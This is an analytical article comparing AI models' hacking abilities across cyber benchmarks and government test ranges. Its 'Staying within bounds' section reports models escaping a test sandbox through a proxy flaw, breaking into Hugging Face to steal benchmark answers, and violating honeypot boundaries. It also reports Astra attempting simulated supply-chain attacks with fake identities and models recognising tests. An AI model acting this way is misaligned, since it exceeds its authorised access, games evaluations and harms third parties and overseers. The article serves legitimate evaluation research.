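The totals also don't show whether a model succeeds every time or only occasionally. On CyScenarioBench, Astra solved 90% of the scenarios at least once but succeeded in only 59% of its attempts. For a researcher working on a private copy of a program, one success may be enough, because failed attempts only use up time and money. An intruder in a live network may not get a second chance if the first attempt sets off an alarm. Irregular has not published how many attempts each FrontierCyber solve took, so readers can't tell how reliable either model was.

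GPT-6 Cyber did better only on long tasks, and the FrontierCyber totals give those no extra weight. A phone attack with many stages counts as one solve, the same as a single malformed file. In July, Irregular found that the previous-generation model, GPT-5.6 Sol, got worse when a task required consistent reasoning over a long period, and judged it unreliable at carrying out many kinds of operation from start to finish. Improvement on long tasks could therefore matter more in practice than six additional solves.

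It would be hard to measure precisely, though. CyScenarioBench had only ten scenarios in September, so solving one more raises a model's score by ten points. Even a clear rise in the average success rate might come from just two or three scenarios.

### No success against fully hardened targets

In Irregular's September test, Astra never succeeded against fully hardened targets, and in November neither model solved any of the 15 hardest challenges. A model with an 18% chance of solving each of those 15 would still fail them all about one time in 20. A model with a 35% chance would fail all seven of September's Elite challenges about as often. The November result therefore makes frequent success against such targets unlikely, but it doesn't rule out occasional success, which is all an attacker who can try many targets needs. These calculations again treat the challenges as independent, and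 they assume that all of them can be solved, which nobody knows.

Both models scored zero, so the scores also can't show which came closer. GPT-6 Cyber might have found a serious flaw in several of these systems and lacked only the last step, while Astra found nothing, or the other way round. Irregular's records of partial progress could show whether either model came closer.

Some of the successes against other targets depended on weaker defences. When Astra attacked the part of a common browser that runs web pages' code, Irregular had turned off the browser's content sandbox. Astra used a real flaw to run its own code, but it would have needed a second flaw against a browser with ordinary settings. Calling this "breaking into a browser" would make Astra sound more dangerous than the test showed.

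Astra has beaten strong defences in other tests, including OpenAI's operating system trial. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that Astra, with its cyber safeguards disabled, broke through a simulated network with stronger security controls in every completed run, although AISI had not deliberately planted a route in. Irregular's zero therefore applies to the systems it chose and its limits on time and resources. It doesn't show that GPT-6 Cyber or Astra can't break into well-defended systems.

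## Why do OpenAI's own tests put GPT-6 Cyber ahead of GPT-6 Astra?

OpenAI's main evidence that GPT-6 Cyber is better at hacking than GPT-6 Astra comes from ExploitGym, a test in which a model must turn a known flaw into a working attack. In OpenAI's launch results, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%, GPT-6 Astra 42.4% and GPT-5.6 Cyber 32.1%. Luck alone is unlikely to explain a six-point lead on a test this large. But OpenAI ran Astra through Daybreak Blue, which leaves the model's trained refusals in place, so part of the lead may come from tasks that Astra refused. ExploitGym also doesn't test whether a model can find flaws, which is a large part of Irregular's FrontierCyber.

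According to Shao, OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Cyber outperforms Astra on "most" cyber tasks, so Astra may have done as well or better on some.

### What ExploitGym measures

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) introduced the test in May. According to Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026), it grew out of two projects. Zhun Wang's group at the University of California, Berkeley, had built CyberGym, a test of how well AI agents analyse flaws. Nico Schiller, at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, had started on a prototype for testing exploitation when a CyberGym researcher gave a talk there, and the two groups found they were planning much the same thing. Researchers from UC Santa Barbara and Arizona State University also took part.

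The ExploitGym paper also has authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The academics designed the test, while the companies commented on the design, gave access to their models and helped run some of the experiments.

The test contains 898 real flaws that developers have since fixed. There are 520 in ordinary programs such as the video software FFmpeg, 185 in Chrome's V8 engine, and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. For each flaw, the model gets the source code, a description and an input that triggers the flaw, but by default it does not get the fix. The model must build on the input until it can run code on a separate target without permission.

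That can take a lot of work. In one task, the supplied input caused only a harmless error in the ordinary version of V8. GPT-5.4, an older OpenAI model, found that a different kind of object would make V8 read memory it shouldn't. It used this to locate other parts of the program, then redirected V8 into running a helper program that could read a protected file. The attack took 71 minutes and cost about $16, but it stopped working when the researchers switched the standard defences back on.

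As in FrontierCyber, the model proves its success with a hidden flag. ExploitGym also requires the attack to use the flaw the model was given, which AI judges check by reading the records. The researchers compared two of these judges with human experts on 58 records. One agreed with the experts on all 58, and the other on 56. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 counted, because it captured the other 90 through a flaw other than the one it was given.

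Wang and colleagues allowed one attempt of up to two hours per flaw and ran their main experiment with the standard defences off. Nobody knows the highest possible score, since some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit.

### Did OpenAI run the published version?

OpenAI probably ran a variant of ExploitGym. It used an internal implementation in August, and its scores do not fit the published settings very well. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* gives two results from June, and noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives one from September.

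| Date (2026) | Tester | Model | ExploitGym score |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | The test's designers | GPT-5.5 | 13.4% |
| June | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 25.95% |
| June | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Cyber | 39.5% |
| September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% |
| November | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Cyber | 32.1% |
| November | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra with Daybreak Blue | 42.4% |
| November | OpenAI | GPT-6 Cyber | 48.5% |

GPT-5.5 scored almost twice as high when OpenAI tested it as it did in the paper. OpenAI may have allowed more time, which would have helped, since GPT-5.5 hit the two-hour limit on 36% of the tasks in the paper. Or OpenAI may have counted every captured flag, regardless of which flaw the model used. By that count, GPT-5.5 would have scored 23.4% in the paper, close to OpenAI's figure.

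OpenAI also seems to have changed the tasks, limits or scoring it used for ExploitGym after June. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement in August that GPT-5.6 Cyber outperformed GPT-5.5 Cyber on the benchmark. Yet the 32.1% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6 Cyber in November is well below GPT-5.5 Cyber's 39.5% from June.

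The 48.5% figure can't come from a single attempt at each of the 898 tasks, because solving 435 of them would give 48.4% and solving 436 would give 48.6%. OpenAI probably averaged several attempts or used a different number of tasks.

A variant is fine for comparing the three November scores with one another, as long as OpenAI tested all three models in the same way. It may not have, because Astra's score is identical to the one from September, which suggests that OpenAI may have reused the old result instead of testing Astra again. If so, the two-month gap matters less here than in FrontierCyber, because ExploitGym's targets are old versions of software that nobody is repairing. But an improved harness or a bigger budget in November would have helped only GPT-6 Cyber.

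If each model attempted 898 tasks once, the standard error of the 6.1-point lead is about 2.3 points, and the 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 10.7 points. Two equally good models would produce a gap this wide about 1% of the time. This calculation treats the tasks as independent, so it probably understates the uncertainty, because the 520 flaws in ordinary programs come from 161 projects.

The November scores also suggest that OpenAI's security training adds less than a better underlying model does. Astra, a general model with its refusals intact, beat GPT-5.6 Cyber, the previous generation's security model, by 10.3 points. The underlying model probably improved by more than that, because GPT-5.6 Cyber had already had security training.

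### What Astra can do and what it agrees to do

OpenAI's announcement also includes a test called RemoteExploitBench, which, judging by its name, involves breaking into machines over a network. Press coverage says that GPT-6 Cyber scored 95% and that Astra, used through Daybreak Blue, refused every task. Those figures may be wrong, because a reporter could have mixed them up with similar results from a different OpenAI test. In that test, which measured willingness to complete requests, GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95.0% in August and GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue completed 2.0%.

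If the coverage is right, RemoteExploitBench measures which tasks Astra will attempt, not how well it would do them. Astra can clearly do this kind of work. The database flaw that Irregular watched it exploit in September was present in the latest release, and an attacker would have needed only network access to use it.

Refusals still matter to customers. The Hacker News' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 100% on ExploitBench as OpenAI Blocks PoC Exploit Requests* (2026) reported that OpenAI limited the released Astra to code review and patching after tests showed that it could develop exploits. A company that wants an AI model to test its defences by attacking them gets little from a skilled model that refuses to do so. The scores of 95% and zero would help that company compare the two products, but they are a poor guide to which model is better at hacking.

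ExploitGym is harder to interpret, because Astra scored 42.4% and so can't have refused every task. If it refused some tasks at random and did as well as GPT-6 Cyber on the rest, it would have had to refuse about one in eight to finish six points behind (1 − 42.4/48.5 ≈ 12.6%).

In the ExploitGym paper, GPT-5.4 refused 36 of the 898 tasks, or 4%, with the outer filters off. If Astra refused at that rate, refusals would explain a little under two points of GPT-6 Cyber's lead. But Astra's rate could be much higher, because GPT-5.4 is an older model and GPT-5.6 Sol completed almost none of the requests in OpenAI's August test, even through Daybreak Blue.

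OpenAI's outer filters can't be the main reason for the gap, because Astra could not have scored 42.4% under similar filters. When the researchers turned those filters back on for GPT-5.5, it solved nothing. The filters stopped 88.2% of the attempts before GPT-5.5 had used a single tool, and in the rest it never got beyond studying the target.

The cleanest comparison is between GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber. Shao reports that OpenAI trains its Cyber models both to improve specialised skills and to refuse less, so a higher score from one Cyber model to the next could come mostly from fewer refusals. In the August test, GPT-5.5 Cyber completed only 57.3% of the requests, according to The Hacker News (2026), but GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95.0%, which left little room for refusals to fall further. Most of GPT-6 Cyber's 16-point lead over GPT-5.6 Cyber on ExploitGym should therefore come from greater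 skill, provided that GPT-5.6 Cyber was about as willing to do ExploitGym's tasks as those in the August test.

### Staying within bounds

The models that broke into Hugging Face in July were working on ExploitGym. OpenAI had closed off the test environment except for a proxy through which the models could install software packages. The models used a zero-day in the proxy to get out, then broke into Hugging Face and took the test's solutions from its production database. OpenAI judged that they were fixated on solving ExploitGym and had no wider aim.

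OpenAI based the ExploitGym Honeypot test on this incident. According to Riley, it consists of a difficult assignment surrounded by supporting services that are deliberately easy to break into. Attacking any of those services is a violation. GPT-6 Cyber's violation rate was 0.07%, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6 Cyber, and fell to zero when OpenAI added the safety instructions it uses in deployment. GPT-6 Astra had no violations.

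GPT-6 Cyber does slightly worse than Astra on this test, though the difference may be meaningless. OpenAI must have graded at least 1,334 runs to get a rate that rounds to 0.07%. If it graded about that many, GPT-6 Cyber committed one violation. A model with no violations in that many runs could still have a true rate of up to about 0.2%, so Astra's zero and the zero with instructions would both be weak evidence of a difference. With ten times as many runs, the differences would be real. In either case, the improvement over GPT-5.6 Cyber is far too large to be chance.

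Neither Riley nor Shao describes the violations. A customer would want those details, because a clumsy attack on a neighbouring service counts the same in the test as a break-in that reaches other people's data.

OpenAI is also concerned that models recognise tests. A model that suspects an easy target is bait might leave it alone during the test but attack a similar one in real use. Six days after publishing its system card for Astra, OpenAI updated the card to caution that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and told readers to consider this together with the card's findings on models' awareness of being tested. The update also clarified how the honeypot test relates to Astra's training, which matters because a model trained on very similar situations could pass without having learned restraint in general.

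Astra's record elsewhere supports the caution. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that the card also covers independent evaluations in which Astra attempted simulated attacks on open-source maintainers and created fake identities. It also quotes a September result in which GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. GPT-5.6 Cyber comes from Sol, so its November rate of 5.51% is surprisingly low. Either its security training had already made it less likely to exceed its authorised target, or the two figures come from different tests.

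### Why did Irregular find no lead?

Irregular found Astra two points ahead on FrontierCyber, while OpenAI's own tests put GPT-6 Cyber ahead. The best-supported explanation for the disagreement is that the tests measure different skills, though chance may also account for much of it. Refusals probably contributed, but by an unknown amount. OpenAI may also have given GPT-6 Cyber a better harness or a larger budget, but that is still a guess.

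The results conflict less than they seem to. By the rough calculation for FrontierCyber, GPT-6 Cyber could be anywhere from 9.7 points behind Astra to 5.6 points ahead. On ExploitGym, it is between 1.5 and 10.7 points ahead. A true lead of two to five points would fit both. If the true lead were the same on both tests, chance would produce a disagreement at least this large about 7% of the time. This assumes that a point means the same on both tests, and it may not.

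ExploitGym gives the model the flaw to exploit. If OpenAI's training mainly made the model better at writing exploits, it would help less on a test like FrontierCyber, where an attempt can fail because the model never finds a usable flaw.

The previous generation showed a similar pattern, with GPT-5.6 Cyber ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym but behind it on the test that included a written report. OpenAI attributed the second result to the reports, so it is only weak evidence about how well the model finds flaws. The Next Web concluded that the specialist model was better at the narrow attacking task but not at every part of the work around it. OpenAI's campaigns on Firefox and the Linux kernel show that GPT-6 Cyber can find flaws, but for Linux, OpenAI compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol, not Astra.

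The tests also differ in which defences they leave on. FrontierCyber mostly leaves a target's normal defences on. OpenAI probably ran ExploitGym with at least some defences off, since it describes ExploitBench as the test that keeps more of them on. Changing the defences can greatly change the gap between two models. In the ExploitGym paper, GPT-5.5 solved 120 tasks and GPT-5.4 solved 54. When the researchers repeated the solved tasks with standard defences on, GPT-5.5 solved 21 and GPT-5.4 solved 3. So a model's lead against weakened targets doesn't show how large its lead would be against normal ones.

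GPT-6 Cyber may also score higher because it follows instructions. OpenAI trained it to stay within the limits a researcher sets, and the published version of ExploitGym rejects attacks that use any flaw but the assigned one, while FrontierCyber accepts any route to the flag. A model that keeps to its assignment could thus score higher on ExploitGym without being better at hacking. This explanation works only if OpenAI kept the assigned-flaw rule in its own tests, and GPT-5.5's high score in June gives some reason to think it did not.

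Irregular found GPT-6 Cyber stronger on tasks with many steps, and ExploitGym's tasks also tend to take many steps. In the ExploitGym paper, GPT-5.5's successful runs lasted 50 minutes on average and took 257 calls to the model. GPT-6 Cyber's lead on ExploitGym and its advantage on Irregular's long tasks could both come from being better at sustaining long work.

Refusals can explain the disagreement only if Astra refused more often in OpenAI's test than in Irregular's, which is plausible. ExploitGym explicitly asks for an exploit, whereas a model trained to refuse attack work may be less likely to refuse some FrontierCyber objectives, such as reading a protected file. Irregular may also have had a version of Astra with fewer safeguards than the one Daybreak Blue provides. A count of Astra's refusals in each test would show whether it refused more often in OpenAI's.

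The ExploitGym paper shows how much the time limit can affect a model's score. The researchers gave Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, six hours per task instead of two. It had solved 127 tasks after two hours and 204 by the end. In the main experiment, the same model solved 157 tasks within two hours, so the two runs differed by 30 tasks, or more than three percentage points, after the same amount of time. A modest difference in how OpenAI ran its two models could produce a six-point lead, but OpenAI has reported nothing to indicate that it ran them differently.

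## What have other outside testers found, and did they test GPT-6 Cyber?

Irregular is the only tester outside OpenAI with a known result for GPT-6 Cyber. A month after the release, nobody else appears to have published a score for the model. Several organisations published hacking tests this autumn, but on other models:

- AISI published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* on 1 December. It also covers GPT-5.6 Sol, but not GPT-6 Cyber.
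- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre, published a cyber assessment on 17 September, seven weeks before GPT-6 Cyber came out. According to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, it covers GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run).
- Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, announced a new hacking test six days after GPT-6 Cyber's release. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that this test was also of GLM-5.3.
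- The consulting firm Booz Allen ranks 30 models in its Cyber Weapon Index. Booz Allen (2026) last updated the ranking on 28 October, eight days before the release.

The academic teams behind public tests such as ExploitGym don't appear to have published a score either.

We can infer little about how good GPT-6 Cyber is from this lack of published results, because few people can use the model and careful tests take time to write up. AISI, for example, published its results 18 days after it finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra. Government testers may also have examined GPT-6 Cyber without publishing anything.

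Among outside organisations that work with the model's output, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, comes closest to providing a result. Riley reports that an early research campaign with GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated high severity, and that Mozilla has since fixed many of them. Mozilla's ratings and fixes are good evidence that the flaws were real, but they don't show how many flaws the model missed or how many GPT-6 Astra would have found with the same budget.

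### Zero Energy

Of the other tests, AISI's is the most informative because it included GPT-6 Astra, the model from which OpenAI made GPT-6 Cyber. AISI ran the models on Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026).

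Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network. AISI worked with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. The network follows many of the practices that security experts recommend to real companies.

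AISI built a weak path into each of its earlier ranges, so a good enough model could always get through. It built none into Zero Energy, so a model that succeeds must have found a route the designers didn't mean to leave open. A failure would be harder to interpret, as it is in FrontierCyber.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
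| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run doesn't count because an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped it, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). If that run counted as a failure, GPT-6 Astra would have solved 11 of 12.

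AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." AISI also saw behaviour that was new in its ranges. The models formed theories about the network, ran experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools when existing ones didn't work.

The solve counts come from too few runs to show which Astra is more reliable. A model that succeeds only 76% of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding in all 11 runs (0.76¹¹ ≈ 0.05), and one that succeeds 78% of the time would have about the same chance of succeeding in all 12. However, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took a little over a third as long as GPT-6 Astra's and cost about 40% as much.

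The gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol is too wide to be luck. Irregular's September result, which came from a very different method, also showed a large jump between these generations. OpenAI's claim of a further jump from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6 Cyber has no similar outside support.

AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's view that both Astras meet OpenAI's Critical threshold. OpenAI assigns this rating itself, and AISI's conclusion is the first outside support for it. That support applies mainly to the threshold's second condition, which concerns whole attacks rather than single flaws.

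### What the Zero Energy result leaves open

AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards disabled and cautions that the results don't reflect public use. GPT-6.2 Astra would probably refuse an ordinary customer's request to break into a company long before the task exceeded the model's abilities.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also points out that the simulated company had no security team watching. This matters a lot because the models took so long. GPT-6 Astra was active in the network for nearly two days in its median run, and its experiments and failed attempts would have given real defenders many chances to notice something odd, cut off a computer or reset a password. GPT-6.2 Astra would have given them less time, but 15 hours still covers at least one working shift in a company that monitors its network around the clock.

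A setup error gave the model a head start, too, by leaving an unintended foothold inside the network. The result is therefore better evidence that the model can take over a network from within than that it can get in from outside. The error also weakens the claim that AISI left no way in, since an accidental weakness can help an attacker as much as a deliberate one.

Still, if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same foothold, the foothold can't be the main reason for the success, because Sol failed every attempt. Real companies make setup errors, and attackers often start with a stolen password or an infected laptop. A model that can turn a small opening into control of a hardened network is dangerous even if it didn't create the opening.

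### Does the result carry over to GPT-6 Cyber?

GPT-6 Cyber could very probably complete Zero Energy too. Its extra training in vulnerability research is unlikely to have erased the skills Astra used to complete 11 runs. Irregular also found GPT-6 Cyber stronger than Astra on long tasks with many steps, and taking over a whole network is such a task.

It might not succeed every time, because extra training in one skill can make a model worse at another. Breaking into a company network takes skills such as stealing login details and using them to move between computers, which have little to do with finding software flaws. OpenAI hasn't published anything showing how the extra training affected those skills.

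The training to stay within authorised targets could also affect the results. In a range where every machine is an authorised target, it should do no harm as long as the instructions are clear about that. If they are vague, GPT-6 Cyber might leave alone a server that Astra would have attacked, and that server could be the only route further into the network.

The time and cost figures are a weaker guide to GPT-6 Cyber than the success rates. The two Astras both solved every completed run, but one took almost three times as long as the other. GPT-6 Cyber could likewise match GPT-6 Astra's success rate and be much faster or slower. A security team that pays by the token might find time and cost figures for GPT-6 Cyber more useful than its success rate.

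AISI disabled the safeguards that most Astra users face. GPT-6 Cyber refuses fewer requests, so its approved users can probably do more of what AISI measured than most Astra users can.

OpenAI didn't build GPT-6 Cyber on GPT-6.2 Astra, so GPT-6.2 Astra's results are a poor guide to how GPT-6 Cyber would perform. Headlines about the range mostly report GPT-6.2 Astra's five-hour run, but GPT-6 Cyber could be much slower.

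AISI tested a pre-release copy of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, within days of GPT-6 Cyber's release. It may have prioritized GPT-6.2 Astra because that model was about to reach far more people. Even if AISI had included GPT-6 Cyber, the test could hardly have shown that it was better at hacking than GPT-6 Astra, except in speed or cost, because GPT-6 Astra had already solved every completed run on the range.

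### The Last Ones and open-weight models

AISI's older ranges are easier, so they are more useful for comparing weaker models. The best known is The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network with about 20 computers in four sections. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

The leading closed models of the spring and summer could often finish The Last Ones. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, quotes AISI's finding from May that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview solved it in 6 of 10 attempts. The same version solved a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved The Last Ones in 7 of 10 attempts, but a difference of one success in ten attempts is too small to rank Sol above Mythos Preview.

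Sol got through The Last Ones in most attempts but never through Zero Energy, which shows how much difference the planted weaknesses make. A score on one of the older ranges is therefore a poor guide to how a model would do against a network whose owners had tried to close every route of attack.

In July, AISI used The Last Ones to study how far open-weight models trail closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, mainly with Anthropic's older Claude models. It doesn't discuss GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted model from June, so it can't directly show how far the open models trailed the best closed models of the time.

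AISI gave each model 10 runs of up to 100 million tokens each, then averaged the number of steps completed. GLM-5.2, released in June, got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out a little under seven months earlier. GLM-5.2 kept pace with the stronger Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best at hacking even when it was new.

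A model can stall because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan, and the number of steps can't distinguish the two. AISI treats its range results as weaker evidence than its second comparison, which used 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering, web attacks and cryptography. The tasks range from those a technically minded beginner could do to those that usually require ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task.

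GLM-5.2 did better on the short tasks, roughly matching the strongest models from four months earlier at every level of difficulty. AISI's overall estimate was that open models were four to seven months behind, with the four months coming from the short tasks and the seven from the range. In AISI's internal tests through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

The open models were also cheaper to run. At list prices, a full-length run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker can afford many failed runs at about a dollar each, but extra attempts don't help if the model always stalls at the same step.

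CAISI similarly judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

The size of this gap indicates how long OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-6 Cyber can keep such skills from attackers. Developers can withdraw a closed model or block a user, but once people have downloaded an open-weight model, they can remove its safeguards and run it unmonitored. AISI warns against projecting its estimate forward. GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps AISI has seen. In July, nobody could tell whether open models would match those jumps as quickly.

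### Epoch AI's combined index

Epoch AI has a more recent estimate of the gap. Its Cyber-ECI (Epoch Capabilities Index) puts models on a single scale even if they didn't all take the same tests. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the group built the index in June from about fifteen benchmarks, including ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's ranges and Irregular's CyScenarioBench.

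The cyber version is a modification of Epoch's general index, which gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise as ability increases. A computer finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the published scores together. If model A beats B on one test and B beats C on another, the index can place A above C even though A and C were never scored on the same test.

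This works only if 100% is achievable, but ExploitGym's designers told Epoch privately that they think only 60–70% of the flaws it includes allow an attacker to run code. Epoch therefore treats 65% as a perfect score.

If the same ceiling applied to OpenAI's version of ExploitGym, GPT-6 Cyber's 48.5% would be 75% of the maximum possible score, and GPT-6 Astra's 42.4% would be 65%. The gap between them would grow from six points to more than nine. Epoch found in June that its results hardly changed with any ceiling of 50% or more, but GPT-6 Cyber's score is now almost 50%. If the new models are added to the index, the choice of ceiling will matter more than before.

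The index also has the weaknesses of the benchmarks and scores it combines. Epoch is independent of the model makers, but many of the scores it uses come from OpenAI's system cards or Anthropic's own reports, and each company chose its own harness and budget. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model writes exploits, and only one focuses on defence. On several, the best models score so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them.

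In June, Epoch estimated that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, though the 90% interval was wide, at 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

In October, Epoch used the index to compare open and closed models. Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 scored highest among open-weight models, about level with the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported the same figure in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October, two weeks before GPT-6 Cyber's release.

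Epoch's estimate is at the upper end of AISI's range of four to seven months. Together, the two estimates make a gap of about half a year more credible than either would alone. They don't show that the gap had grown since July, because the two groups used different tests and different open models.

Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic report a slightly shorter gap. They wrote in late September that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview had done five months earlier, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. Anthropic competes with GLM's maker, Zhipu AI, and favours restricted release, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But Epoch's own test supports the claim about GLM-5.3's skill, since the model built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each by studying fixes that had not yet reached users.

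If the gap stays at six to seven months, an open-weight model should match GPT-6 Astra's hacking skills in March or April 2027. If Irregular is right that Astra and GPT-6 Cyber are broadly comparable, that model will nearly match GPT-6 Cyber too. Defenders therefore may not get two more months to prepare, even though GPT-6 Cyber came out two months after Astra.

### Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index

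Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) introduced an index based on the firm's own tests rather than scores collected from others. The report gives results for nine American and nine Chinese models. Each model's score is the average of two parts, each out of 100.

One part measures how well a model finds flaws in compiled software without seeing the source code. Most programs reach customers in compiled form. In the easier task, the model looks for flaws that Booz Allen has planted in a small piece of code. In the harder one, it searches a much larger piece for flaws that nobody knows about.

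The other part measures how far a model gets in breaking into a live corporate network. Booz Allen counts seven stages, from scouting the network to taking control of the system that manages all its accounts. Each model tries this twice, once starting with a login and once without one. It runs commands from a real attacking computer, without special hacking tools or a harness.

Booz Allen bases its scores on what the network's logs and sensors recorded, so a model's false claim of success doesn't raise its score. The firm calls this independent verification. The logs are independent of the model, but Booz Allen built the network, ran the tests and read the logs itself.

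Claude Mythos led the first ranking, with 74 for finding flaws and 86 for attacking the network, for an index score of 80. Booz Allen judged it the only one of the 18 models able to carry out a whole attack, although three others also reached full control of the network, possibly only when they had a login. All but one of the 18 got into the network by themselves.

The October update expanded the ranking to 30 models and put Claude Opus 5 first. GPT-6.1 Sol, a general OpenAI model, came fourth. The best Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, came seventh and scored 70 on the attack part, up from the previous Chinese best of 47.

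The attack part may already be too easy for the top models. Opus 5 took full control of the network in every attempt, with and without a login, yet the highest score by an American model was 86. Perhaps the best models don't need one of the seven stages, since completing six would earn 86 if all the stages counted equally. Whatever the reason, it would be hard to use the attack part to show that GPT-6 Cyber was better than Opus 5.

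Refusals also distort the ranking. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused to attack the network, and Booz Allen marks such models in its table. A model that scored 80 for finding flaws but refused every attack would get an index score of 40, the same as a model that attempted both tasks and scored 40 on each. GPT-6 Cyber might rank above GPT-6 Astra on this index just because it refuses less. The flaw-finding score would be more informative, because models that refuse to attack will often still look for flaws, and OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to find them.

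The lack of a harness is a bigger limitation. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that Booz Allen gave an attack harness to a model that had ranked 15th, and the model then matched the leader. Real attackers and security teams use such software, and GPT-6 Cyber's customers can run it in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The ranking of models without a harness may therefore be a poor guide to which one would do best in practice.

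Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in alarming readers. Booz Allen (2026) announced the index together with Guile, its new product for defending against autonomous AI attacks, and the firm uses the report to urge the United States to speed up its work on AI attack and defence. This is a reason to be wary of the firm's language, such as the word "weapon" in the index's name, and of its claim that critical thresholds have been crossed. But Booz Allen has no obvious motive to favour one American model over another, so the ranking is less suspect than the conclusions the firm draws from it.

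## How does GPT-6 Cyber compare with rival models in attack?

No published test appears to have run GPT-6 Cyber and a rival's current model under the same conditions. The closest comparison is a table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which lists two restricted models' scores on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long attacks. Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% and GPT-6 Cyber scored 61%. But Anthropic notes in a footnote that each company's scores come from different tasks, so easier tasks could explain some or all of the 15-point gap.

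The available scores suggest that Mythos 5.2 is better at long operations. It is unclear which model is better at writing exploits, because GPT-6 Cyber's main result there is on ExploitGym, where Mythos 5.2 has no known score. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, which Irregular also tested, was far behind GPT-6 Cyber.

### Claude Mythos 5.2 and the other rivals

Mythos 5.2 is the closest match for GPT-6 Cyber in date and access. Anthropic released it on 9 November, four days after GPT-6 Cyber, and organisations have to apply to use it. OpenAI made GPT-6 Cyber a specialist by giving GPT-6 Astra extra security training, while Mythos 5.2 is a general model with fewer restrictions. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), it is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, which is open to everyone but has strong safeguards against misuse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and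 Mythos 5.2*, writes that the only difference is Mythos 5.2's looser safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity.

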